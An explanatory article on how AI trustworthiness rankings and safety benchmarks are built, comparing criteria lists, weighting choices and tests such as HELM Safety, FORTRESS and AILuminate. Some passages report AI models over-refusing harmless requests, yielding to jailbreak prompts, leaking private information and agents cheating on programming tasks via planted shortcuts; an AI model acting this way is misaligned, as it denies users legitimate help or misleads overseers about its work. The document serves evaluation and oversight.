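# Ranking AI models and developers by shared criteria of trustworthiness

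## What is ranked, by what criteria, and who answers for the result

AI trustworthiness rankings are published lists that order AI models, or the companies behind them, by properties such as safety, honesty, privacy and openness. Universities, testing companies and advocacy groups compile them, partly to help people choose which model to use.

Models can rank differently depending on the criterion. A buyer who wants a chatbot that doesn't make things up might compare Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Claude does better on hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a false answer instead of admitting uncertainty, with 26% against Gemini's 50%. But Gemini is among the three strongest models in overall performance across subject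 areas, and Claude is not.

Both results come from the same test, AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. Its overall score goes up for a right answer, goes down for a wrong one and doesn't change when the model declines to answer. So a cautious model that often declines can have a low hallucination rate but a middling overall score. The two lists measure different things, and the buyer has to work out which matters for the job.

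Outside groups compile such lists because developers' own reports are hard to compare. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers, and developers choose which benchmarks to report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) objected that companies reported safety results from a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks. They cited Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. To address this, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. In 2026, Stanford HAI looked for reported results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of safety and related properties, and most were still missing. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two of the benchmarks. Companies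 do test their models internally, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that allows comparison.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. People can trust something that doesn't deserve it or distrust something that does. For AI, trustworthiness means the properties that would justify relying on a system or its developer.

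*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some of the papers used questionnaires or counted how often people went along with a system's answer. These methods measure what users think of a system but don't show whether the users are right.

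According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust can be justified, meaning that it rests on good evidence, without being well-grounded, which requires that the trusted party really is trustworthy. A ranking can only help with the evidence, so a buyer who reads it carefully may act reasonably and still pick a bad model. The encyclopedia also describes trust as usually having three parts: A trusts B to do X. A list of "the most trustworthy models" leaves out X. The buyer in the opening example got two answers because X was admitting ignorance in one case and being right across many subjects in the other.

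Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock hasn't betrayed them. A model is arguably closer to the alarm clock, but the company that sells the model makes promises and can break them.

### Models and companies

That difference affects what a list ranks. On privacy, for example, whether a chatbot will reveal a stranger's phone number is a property of the model, and a tester can find out by asking it. How long the company keeps its customers' conversations and whether it trains new models on them are properties of the company. A tester can't find these out by questioning the chatbot, so someone has to read the company's policies and, ideally, check that it follows them.

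Some publishers therefore grade companies instead of models. One is the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that the institute's summer index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, even though the reviewers criticised the company's military work, which no test of Claude's answers would detect.

A model cannot always be judged separately from the company behind it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a new safety index, explains that the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) on its own machines, without safety filters. A proprietary model's score may therefore partly reflect its developer's filters. Testing this way is a sensible imitation of what a determined misuser would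 face, but it means that the index sometimes scores a model and sometimes a whole product.

### From criterion to consequence

Every ranking follows roughly the same steps: criterion, indicator, test or other evidence, score, weight, rank order and consequence. Privacy is a good example of how much happens between the criterion and the consequence.

The criterion is the property that somebody cares about. Stanford HAI defines privacy as the protection of people's confidentiality, anonymity, informed consent and control over personal data, all the way from collection to reuse. That is a broad idea, and nobody can measure it directly. (Several governments and standards bodies have lists of criteria, and privacy is on most of them.)

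The ranker needs an indicator, an observable fact that stands in for the criterion. Artificial Analysis lists two candidates in its catalogue of risks, disclosure of personal information and disclosure of training data. Both concern confidentiality. Neither shows whether the people in the training data consented to being there, so they leave part of the criterion unmeasured.

A benchmark might contain 200 requests for the home addresses of private individuals, plus 200 harmless requests that look similar, such as one for the address of a public library. A scorer, often another AI model following written instructions, decides whether each answer passes. The instructions have to settle awkward cases, such as whether it counts as a disclosure if the chatbot gives the street but not the house number.

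If the model declines 180 of the 200 harmful requests, its score is a refusal rate of 90%. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so the test also includes harmless requests to detect over-refusal, the tendency to decline requests that would hurt nobody. Artificial Analysis accounts for this by taking a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

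A composite index combines several indicators into a single number, and each indicator's weight is how much it counts toward that number. Suppose model A scores 90 on privacy and 70 on robustness (roughly, how well it holds up against attacks and unusual inputs), while model B scores 75 and 88. With equal weights, A gets 80 and B gets 81.5, so B comes first. If privacy counts for 60%, A gets 82 and B gets 80.2, so the change in weights alone puts A first.

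Stanford HAI describes an experiment suggesting that developers cannot always improve everything at once. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four collections of faces. Adding noise during training, to stop anyone from picking out an individual's data, improved privacy on all four but lowered accuracy, by as much as 33 percentage points in some configurations. These were small specialised systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. Where such a trade-off exists, whoever sets the weights is deciding which loss is worse.

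Leaving a criterion out gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis did this with privacy in the first version of its index, arguing that the right answer depends too much on context. The choice is defensible, and the company is open about it, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily assume that the model ranked safest is also careful with personal data, which the index does not measure.

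A publisher can also leave the criteria unweighted. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives separate figures for each hazard. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against help with chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and cheating in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Readers who want an overall ranking have to weight these figures themselves.

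Finally, a score can have consequences. A hospital might drop the lower-scoring model from its shortlist, or a newspaper might run an unflattering story. Laws and formal audits can attach heavier consequences.

When two lists cover the same models, rank correlation summarises how far they agree. It runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). Spearman's version, for *n* items without ties, is

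ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's places on the two lists. Suppose one list has five models in the order A, B, C, D, E and another has B, A, C, E, D. Four models have moved by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That sounds like strong agreement, and overall it is. But the lists have different winners, and a buyer who only ever looks at first place would come away with a different model from each.

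### What accountability requires

Whether a ranking can hold AI companies to account depends on what accountability means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which could be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition works for companies too.

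The word "may" is deliberate, because for Bovens the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from simply handing over information. A forum doesn't have to use its power every time, and the consequences can be informal or come from someone else. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone, but can expose bad conduct so that a parliament puts pressure on the minister in charge.

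A ranking supplies part of what accountability requires. It provides information, and a low place is a judgement of sorts that may lose the company customers or good press. But it usually doesn't include an explanation from the developer, because an outside tester can score a model without one and a developer that does badly can keep quiet. The model can't take the company's place here, since somebody has to answer for the decision to release it. Bovens likewise considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because open information doesn't necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum.

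He also discusses school inspections, a close parallel to AI rankings. Inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK had begun to put their reports online, with figures that let parents compare schools. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. If AI companies respond as schools did, a ranking could change their behaviour even when few buyers read it, though a feeling of obligation is weaker than an enforceable duty.

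Public bodies answer to several forums with different criteria, which are likely to reach different verdicts. Bovens calls this "the problem of many eyes." An AI company that places well on one list and poorly on another is in much the same position, and it can choose which verdict to advertise. Rankers also need to explain their own conduct. Mehrotra and colleagues want AI developers who produce a composite trustworthiness score to justify which attributes they chose and how they combined them, and an outside publisher seems to owe its readers at least as much.

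Many lists of criteria also include accountability, next to privacy and safety. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning the organisation's relationship with a forum it answers to. A ranker can try to score the virtue, but a company could score well by publishing plenty of documents even if no forum has any power over it.

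### The case for shared criteria, and the case against

Shared criteria let buyers compare products, at least in principle. If each company defines and tests privacy in its own way, a buyer can't tell whether one product is better than another or just faced an easier test. Shared criteria also help critics, because it is much easier to ask a company why it came last on privacy when everyone has agreed beforehand on what privacy covers. A company that selects its own tests has an obvious reason to select the ones it passes. Taking that choice away may be the most useful thing a shared standard does, even if the standard is mediocre.

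Critics reply that a shared score can look far more exact than it is. A gap of a point and a half between two models may come entirely from an arbitrary choice of weight, and Mehrotra and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to put such different characteristics on a common scale. If everyone settles too early on the properties that are easy to test today, developers will work on those and give too little attention to the ones that nobody yet knows how to measure. People also disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety and which requests a model ought to refuse, so a shared standard applies one group's answers to people who would have answered differently.

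## The main lists of criteria and how far they agree

A publisher that wants to rank AI models can borrow its criteria from lists written by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Borrowing a list makes the ranking easier to defend, but if the lists disagree, the publisher can change the result by choosing a different one.

Five lists are worth comparing. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published seven requirements in 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out seven characteristics in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), named fifteen in *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for all information technology. The other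 two lists, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, have eight criteria each and come from researchers who test large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares four of these lists, all except ISO/IEC's, and concludes that there is still no consensus on the exact criteria. The table below groups the criteria from all five lists by subject. A dash means that a list has no heading for the criterion, though the list may still cover it under another heading.

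| Criterion | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC | TrustLLM | DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Robustness and security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Robustness; security; resilience | Robustness | Adversarial robustness; out-of-distribution robustness; robustness to adversarial demonstrations |
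| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety | Safety | — |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | — | Fairness | Fairness; stereotype bias |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency | — |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability | — |
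| Accuracy and reliability | — | Valid and reliable | Accuracy; reliability | Truthfulness | — |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | — | Controllability | — | — |
| Machine ethics | — | — | — | Machine ethics | Machine ethics |
| Explainability | — | Explainable and interpretable | — | — | — |
| On one list only | Societal and environmental well-being | — | Authenticity; availability; integrity; quality; usability | — | Toxicity |

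Privacy and some form of robustness are on all five lists, and safety, fairness, transparency and accountability are each on four. A ranker who covered these six criteria could reasonably claim to have covered the common core.

Fairness is missing from ISO/IEC's vocabulary, probably because the vocabulary has to work for any IT product, and fairness is rarely a concern for products such as backup systems. DecodingTrust leaves out transparency and accountability, which are hard to test by asking a model questions.

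Steinle counts human oversight among the criteria that appear on only one list, but ISO/IEC's controllability is close to it. A system is controllable if a human or another outside agent can intervene in how it works.

A topic's weight also depends on how many criteria a list splits it into. If every criterion counts equally, robustness makes up 37.5% of the total in DecodingTrust, where it covers three of the eight criteria, and 12.5% in TrustLLM, where it is one of eight. Steinle had to merge and reweight DecodingTrust's three robustness criteria before comparing the two frameworks on robustness.

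*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. Protecting privacy, for example, doesn't make an inaccurate system trustworthy. NIST also considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with any ranking that lets a high score on one characteristic make up for a low score on another.

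### Models, companies and the criteria in between

Some of these criteria, most clearly accountability, describe an organisation more than a model. ISO/IEC defines accountability in two ways. For a system, it means that people can trace each action to whoever or whatever performed it, which largely depends on good records. In governance, it means that a person or organisation has to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results. A chatbot with perfect logs would meet the system definition even if the company behind it never answered to anybody. The governance definition is much closer to Bovens's account but doesn't mention a forum with the power to judge.

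Other criteria concern both AI systems and the organisations that build or use them. Data governance, which the EU pairs with privacy in one requirement, depends on how a company handles its data. Whether a human can oversee a system depends partly on the software and partly on whether the hospital or bank using it has assigned someone to do so. Societal and environmental well-being is mostly about how companies build and use AI. ISO/IEC applies the word "trustworthiness" to organisations as well as products, so its vocabulary can be used to rank both developers and models.

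According to Steinle, TrustLLM measures six criteria: safety, truthfulness, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and robustness. It leaves out transparency and accountability, the two that depend most on the company. Researchers tend to drop such criteria when they turn a mixed list into measurements.

### How each list came about

A committee wrote the EU's list. Its 52 members came from tech companies, NGOs and academia, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of them. So some of the companies that would have to meet the requirements helped write them. A group this large and mixed can presumably agree on a very broad heading, such as "societal and environmental well-being", more easily than on a test for meeting it.

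The group attached an assessment list to help developers and users of AI check each requirement. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reported that the Commission would run a pilot in summer 2019 and that the group would review the list in early 2020. Researchers still use the seven requirements as a reference point, but the requirements are guidance. The European standards with legal effect come from a separate process.

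NIST wrote its list because Congress required it to in a 2020 law. It asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST calls this process "consensus-driven," which seems to mean that anyone could comment and NIST then decided what to do with the comments. This is a looser form of agreement than a vote, but it is open to people who would never get a seat on a committee.

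A government agency's list can also change with the government's priorities. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of these topics is among the seven characteristics, but fairness seems the most likely to be affected, since NIST explains it partly in terms of "equality and equity."

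In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment, called the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the original's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Rankers who cite "the NIST criteria" will now have to say which version they mean.

The joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, in which national standards bodies take part, prepared the vocabulary. It took most of the definitions from older ISO and IEC documents. Where several existed, it chose those that fitted best and sometimes kept two. It also made small but important edits. For example, an earlier definition of privacy covered only intrusions that resulted from "undue or illegal" gathering and use of someone's data. The committee removed that condition, so an intrusion now counts even if a company gathered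 the data lawfully.

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Requiring verification is useful because a company can't qualify just by asserting that its product is safe. But the definition also makes trustworthiness depend on what people expect, so a chatbot that sometimes makes things up could qualify if it does so as often as customers expect. ISO (2022) still lists the first edition as published, at the "close of review" stage.

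TrustLLM and DecodingTrust needed agreement only among the researchers who wrote them. The committees could list criteria without data, but these two papers needed data to produce a score for a criterion. TrustLLM divides its six measured criteria into 31 narrower ones, each with one or more datasets.

Some researchers start again with their own headings. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves. It cites NIST's 2023 list but is organised around four themes of its own, including whether a system's reported improvements are genuine and last through later revisions. None of the five older lists has a heading for that, presumably because few of their authors were thinking about systems that modify themselves.

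The lists also borrow from each other, so their agreement is less independent than it appears in the table. For example, both lists include safety, but NIST took its definitions of safety, reliability, accuracy and robustness nearly word for word from ISO/IEC's vocabulary, so the two lists are not fully independent support for that criterion.

### What researchers write about

Researchers don't give all the listed criteria equal attention. Mehrotra and colleagues checked how often the ISO dimensions of trustworthiness came up in the 43 papers they reviewed, which appeared at the AIES and FAccT conferences between 2018 and 2025. Transparency came up most often, in 21 papers, followed by accountability and explainability in 12 each, controllability in 5, and resilience, robustness and security in 4 each. Safety, reliability and usability came up in 3 each, and provenance (where data or content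 comes from) in 2.

The result reflects the conferences as well as the subject. The "Acc" and "T" in FAccT stand for accountability and transparency, so those were unlikely to come last, and people who work on robustness or safety have other places to publish. The categories are also a little loose, because explainability and provenance aren't among the fifteen characteristics that ISO/IEC names. Still, safety appears in only 3 of the 43 papers on trustworthiness, while several of the best-known rankings measure little else. Academics who write about trustworthy AI and companies that score it may mean largely different things by "trustworthy".

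Three of the researchers first sorted a quarter of the papers separately. Their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After about two months of discussion, they reached 0.91. That final figure is good, but buyers reading a ranking won't have had a similar discussion about what the headings mean.

### Two meanings of fairness

Fairness is on four of the five lists, but a model can satisfy one reasonable definition of it only by violating another. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Of 1,000 applicants from group A, 500 would default (a base rate of 50%), and of 1,000 from group B, 200 would (a base rate of 20%). In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay.

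| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flagged who would default | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, so an applicant who would repay has the same 20% risk of being wrongly flagged in either group. But the model's predictive value, shown in the last row, differs: a flag is right four times out of five in group A and only half the time in group B.

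The bank could try to fix this by cutting the wrongful flags in group B from 160 to 40. Then 160 of the 200 flagged people in group B would default, which is 80%, the same as in group A. But only 5% of the reliable applicants in group B would be wrongly flagged, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would be unequal instead.

The problem is general. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of defaulters that the model flags and *f* the share of repayers it wrongly flags, then

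predictive value = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher predictive value. For a model that catches any defaulters at all, the only exception is when *f* is zero, which means it never flags a reliable applicant. Real models make mistakes, so somebody has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values.

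There are decent arguments for both measures. An applicant who would repay cares about the risk of being wrongly refused, and it seems unjust for that risk to depend on group membership. A loan officer who has only the flag to go on will treat people in group B too harshly if the flag is less reliable for them. NIST doesn't settle the matter, and calls fairness difficult to define because people's perceptions of it differ between cultures and may shift with how a system is used. It also notes that a system with balanced predictions can still be unusable for people with disabilities, which neither measure would detect.

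So two rankers could both take "fairness" from NIST's list, test the same two lending models and rank them in opposite orders without either making an error. People also call a chatbot unfair when it repeats stereotypes, which DecodingTrust scores separately from fairness.

### Two meanings of transparency

Transparency can mean that a company publishes what data it used, how it tested its model and what went wrong. It can also mean that a person affected by a decision learns the reason for it.

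In the loan example, the company that supplies the bank's model could publish 200 pages about it, and a rejected applicant could read them all without finding out why the bank said no. A rival supplier could publish no documents and still have its model give each rejected applicant a clear reason, such as too much existing debt. A ranker who checked public documents would favour the first supplier, while one who talked to applicants would favour the rival.

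NIST separates these ideas better than the other lists do. It uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did and what the decision means for the user. The rejected applicant mostly wants interpretability. ISO/IEC defines transparency separately for information and for systems. Transparent information is open, clear and understandable, among other things, while the definition for systems refers to "openness and accountability." The systems definition therefore makes accountability part of transparency, whereas NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency. A ranker who scores both transparency and accountability is likely to count some evidence twice.

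The two kinds of transparency also carry different risks. Publishing details of a model may give away trade secrets, and NIST accepts that companies need to protect proprietary information. Explaining individual decisions can help attackers. Steinle cites research in which attackers used explanations to extract private information or copy a model, and argues that a system facing adversaries should sometimes explain less. A company might therefore have good reasons to be open in one way and guarded in the other, and a single transparency score would not show which it had chosen.

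### A floor built from what competitors already do

Another way to get common criteria, without first agreeing on definitions, is to look at what some AI companies already do and ask the others to match it. People have tried this mainly for safeguards, the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. It is difficult because, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models.

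FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, introduced its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers have already deployed. A company that falls short can't easily claim that meeting the standard is impossible or too expensive, because its competitors already use those defences.

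Passing is much less informative than failing. FAR.AI says explicitly that meeting the floor doesn't certify a model as secure, whereas a model that fails to meet it has weaknesses that reasonable investment would have prevented. Limiting the claim this way is a strength, because a floor can support a narrow claim well.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also drawn on existing practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the elements shared by twelve companies' published safety policies. Those policies are commitments that a company can break, whereas FAR.AI's floor is based on defences already in use.

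*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The paper also calculates a less demanding "peer ceiling" from the best scores that companies had already achieved. The typical framework fell short of that too, so a typical company could improve its score just by copying its peers.

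A minimum standard based on current practice can't require anything that nobody does yet, so if every developer neglects the same danger, they all pass. The leading companies also shape the rules for everyone else, even if they never sit on a committee. FAR.AI plans to raise its minimum standard as attacks and defences change, so a model that passes one year could fail the next without getting any worse.

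The method works best where developers broadly agree on the goal and differ in how much effort they make. For example, few developers would argue that a chatbot should help someone build a chemical weapon. Fairness is harder, because every bank in the loan example could have a working process for fairness and still define it differently from the others.

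## Tests that turn criteria into scores for models

To turn a criterion into a number, a tester chooses a set of items, collects the model's answers, scores them and averages the results. The main published tests differ at each step, so two "safety scores" can come from very different procedures.

### Items, answers, scorers and averages

HELM Safety, a Stanford project, ran five benchmarks on 24 models in November 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues picked the benchmarks to cover six categories of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

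| Benchmark | Number of items | Kind of item | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions about social bias | Answer key, plus a separate bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Requests that almost anyone would call harmful | AI judge |
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests, used to test jailbreaks | AI judge |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | Attempts to provoke harmful answers | AI judge |
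| XSTest | 450 | Safe and unsafe requests | AI judge |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

BBQ is so large because its questions come from templates filled in with different groups of people. A question might describe two job applicants, one aged 25 and one aged 70, and ask which of them is bad with computers. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older applicant shows bias. SimpleSafetyTests is far smaller, and Kaiyom and colleagues treat it only as a rough lower bound.

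The tester then has to decide how to run the model, including whether to use a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before a customer types anything. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the HELM runs of XSTest didn't use one. Leaving it out tests all the models under the same conditions. But a bank's chatbot nearly always has a system prompt, and it may refuse more or fewer requests than the same model did without one.

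Free-text answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones. The simplest method is to search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this would pass an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway. In the original XSTest study, two human annotators and an AI judge sorted answers on a four-level scale. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, has a list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for each item, which a panel of AI judges answers. For a request to write a scam email, the judges might be asked whether the answer impersonates a real bank and whether it asks for a password. Scale AI, the company that runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, considers this more reliable than keyword checks or one general set of instructions for all items.

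Some tests don't need a judge's opinion. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on programming tasks. Efroni argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, so the benchmark plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to record when an agent takes one. This works well for the planted shortcuts, though an agent could still invent a different one.

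Even a simple average depends on how the tester groups the items. Pooling every item in the table above would give BBQ 59% of the weight and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%. Averaging each benchmark separately and then taking the mean of the five would give each 20%, so a single SimpleSafetyTests prompt would count as much as 585 BBQ questions.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mean safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores varied more by subject, averaging 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Adding more misinformation items would therefore have made nearly every model look safer.

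### What the first academic tests found

DecodingTrust, published in 2023 by Wang, Chen and colleagues, focused on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and scored them on its eight criteria. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests, but it was easier to mislead with jailbreak prompts, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. The study also got both models to leak private information such as email addresses.

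TrustLLM followed in early 2024 and tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. It found that more trustworthy models were generally more useful, and that proprietary models mostly beat open-weight ones, although Meta's Llama 2 models came close. Some models were too cautious. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of the harmless prompts in one test, which would make it nearly unusable for much ordinary work.

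The models in both papers are now several generations old, so a buyer choosing a model in late 2026 won't find a current one in the published results. The papers are still useful for their methods, and Steinle reused their data in 2025 to compare ways of combining scores.

HELM Safety's contribution was to fill gaps in the public results. Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of their 24 models already had public results on the five benchmarks, whether from the developer or from the benchmark's creators. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark had a full, up-to-date result. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, had no result on any of the benchmarks, even for an earlier version. This is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks were in use on the leading models.

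They also complained about secrecy. The UK's AI Safety Institute had recently published results for five models without naming them. Private evaluators had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but outsiders couldn't confirm the findings. HELM Safety evaluated all 120 combinations and published the results.

Stanford has maintained the HELM leaderboard, which by version 1.17.0 had XSTest results for 81 models, up from the original 24. However, Stanford AIMS Lab now marks XSTest as saturated, meaning models score so close to the top that the test barely separates them. A saturated test can still identify an unusually bad model, but it is little help in deciding which of two good models is better.

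### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Most recent safety tests, including *FORTRESS*, measure over-refusal as well as dangerous help. For *FORTRESS*, experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts on three subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart. The benchmark gives each model an average risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, where lower is better.

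| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The two columns rank these four models in exactly opposite orders, so the rank correlation between them is −1. The paper singles out these models to illustrate the trade-off, and four are far too few to show that it holds in general.

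We can think of a model as rating how suspicious each request is and refusing those above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones, and doesn't make the model any better at telling the two apart. Making the ratings more accurate reduces both kinds of error at once. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 suggests that the rate at which one error trades off against the other isn't fixed. o1 scored about 8 points worse on risk and nearly 17 points better on over-refusal.

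How much over-refusal matters depends on the buyer. A hospital pharmacist who asks which dose of a drug is lethal needs an answer, so a model that refuses because it suspects the pharmacist of planning a murder is a bad product for a hospital. A company that sells a homework helper to schools would probably accept some unnecessary refusals. Scale AI ranks models on FORTRESS by risk score and shows the over-refusal score in brackets, so the ranking suits the homework company better than the hospital.

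### Letter grades and legal duties

People tend to take small differences between percentages seriously, so some publishers use grades instead. The best-known graded benchmark is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. Its first version had about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. MLCommons hid around half of the prompts so that developers couldn't train on them. A group of AI evaluators decided whether each answer broke the rules.

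AILuminate grades most systems against a reference built from small open-weight models. A system is Poor if it gives more than 3 times as many rule-breaking answers as the reference, Fair at 1.5 to 3 times, Good at 0.5 to 1.5 times, and Very Good below 0.5 times. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules.

If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, a chatbot that does so in 0.8% is Very Good, and one that does so in 2% is Good. If open-weight models then improve and MLCommons adopts a new reference with a rate of 1%, the first chatbot drops to Good and the second to Fair, though neither has changed. This is defensible because "Good" then means roughly "as safe as you could easily get elsewhere", which helps buyers and keeps pressure on developers. But a company can't compare its grades from different years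 without checking whether the reference changed.

No system was rated Excellent at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models and some smaller models from Google and Microsoft were rated Very Good, while GPT-4o was rated Good. OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, was rated Poor, though its makers had not designed it as a safe consumer product.

COMPL-AI, released in October 2024, is based on the EU AI Act. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI tried to work out what the Act's broad duties would mean for a language model. They translated six principles, which match the EU expert group's seven requirements except for accountability, into 18 technical requirements. They then matched 27 existing benchmarks to those requirements and scored 12 models from 0 to 1.

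Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, at 0.89. The low scores were more useful, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.46 on avoiding discriminatory output. The project also found weaknesses in the benchmarks themselves, with no satisfactory test for some duties. A high score on COMPL-AI is therefore some evidence that a model could meet the Act's technical demands, but compliance also depends on documents and procedures, and only the authorities and courts can settle it.

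A separate project at the University of Toronto, described on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, also derives its dimensions partly from the EU AI Act and gives models letter grades. An A requires 80 points out of 100 and a B requires 65. Every model from second place to sixteenth gets a B, with scores from 79 down to 65. Letter grades discourage readers from making too much of a one-point difference, but they also give the same grade to models 14 points apart.

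GPT-5.5's overall score of 76, a B, is the average of its scores of 59, 100 and 68 on three dimensions. Someone who cares mostly about the first dimension might not think the model deserves a B, because 59 on its own would be a C.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company best known for comparing model capabilities, launched its safety index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. The index combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which focuses on over-refusal. The fifth is the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get around their refusals.

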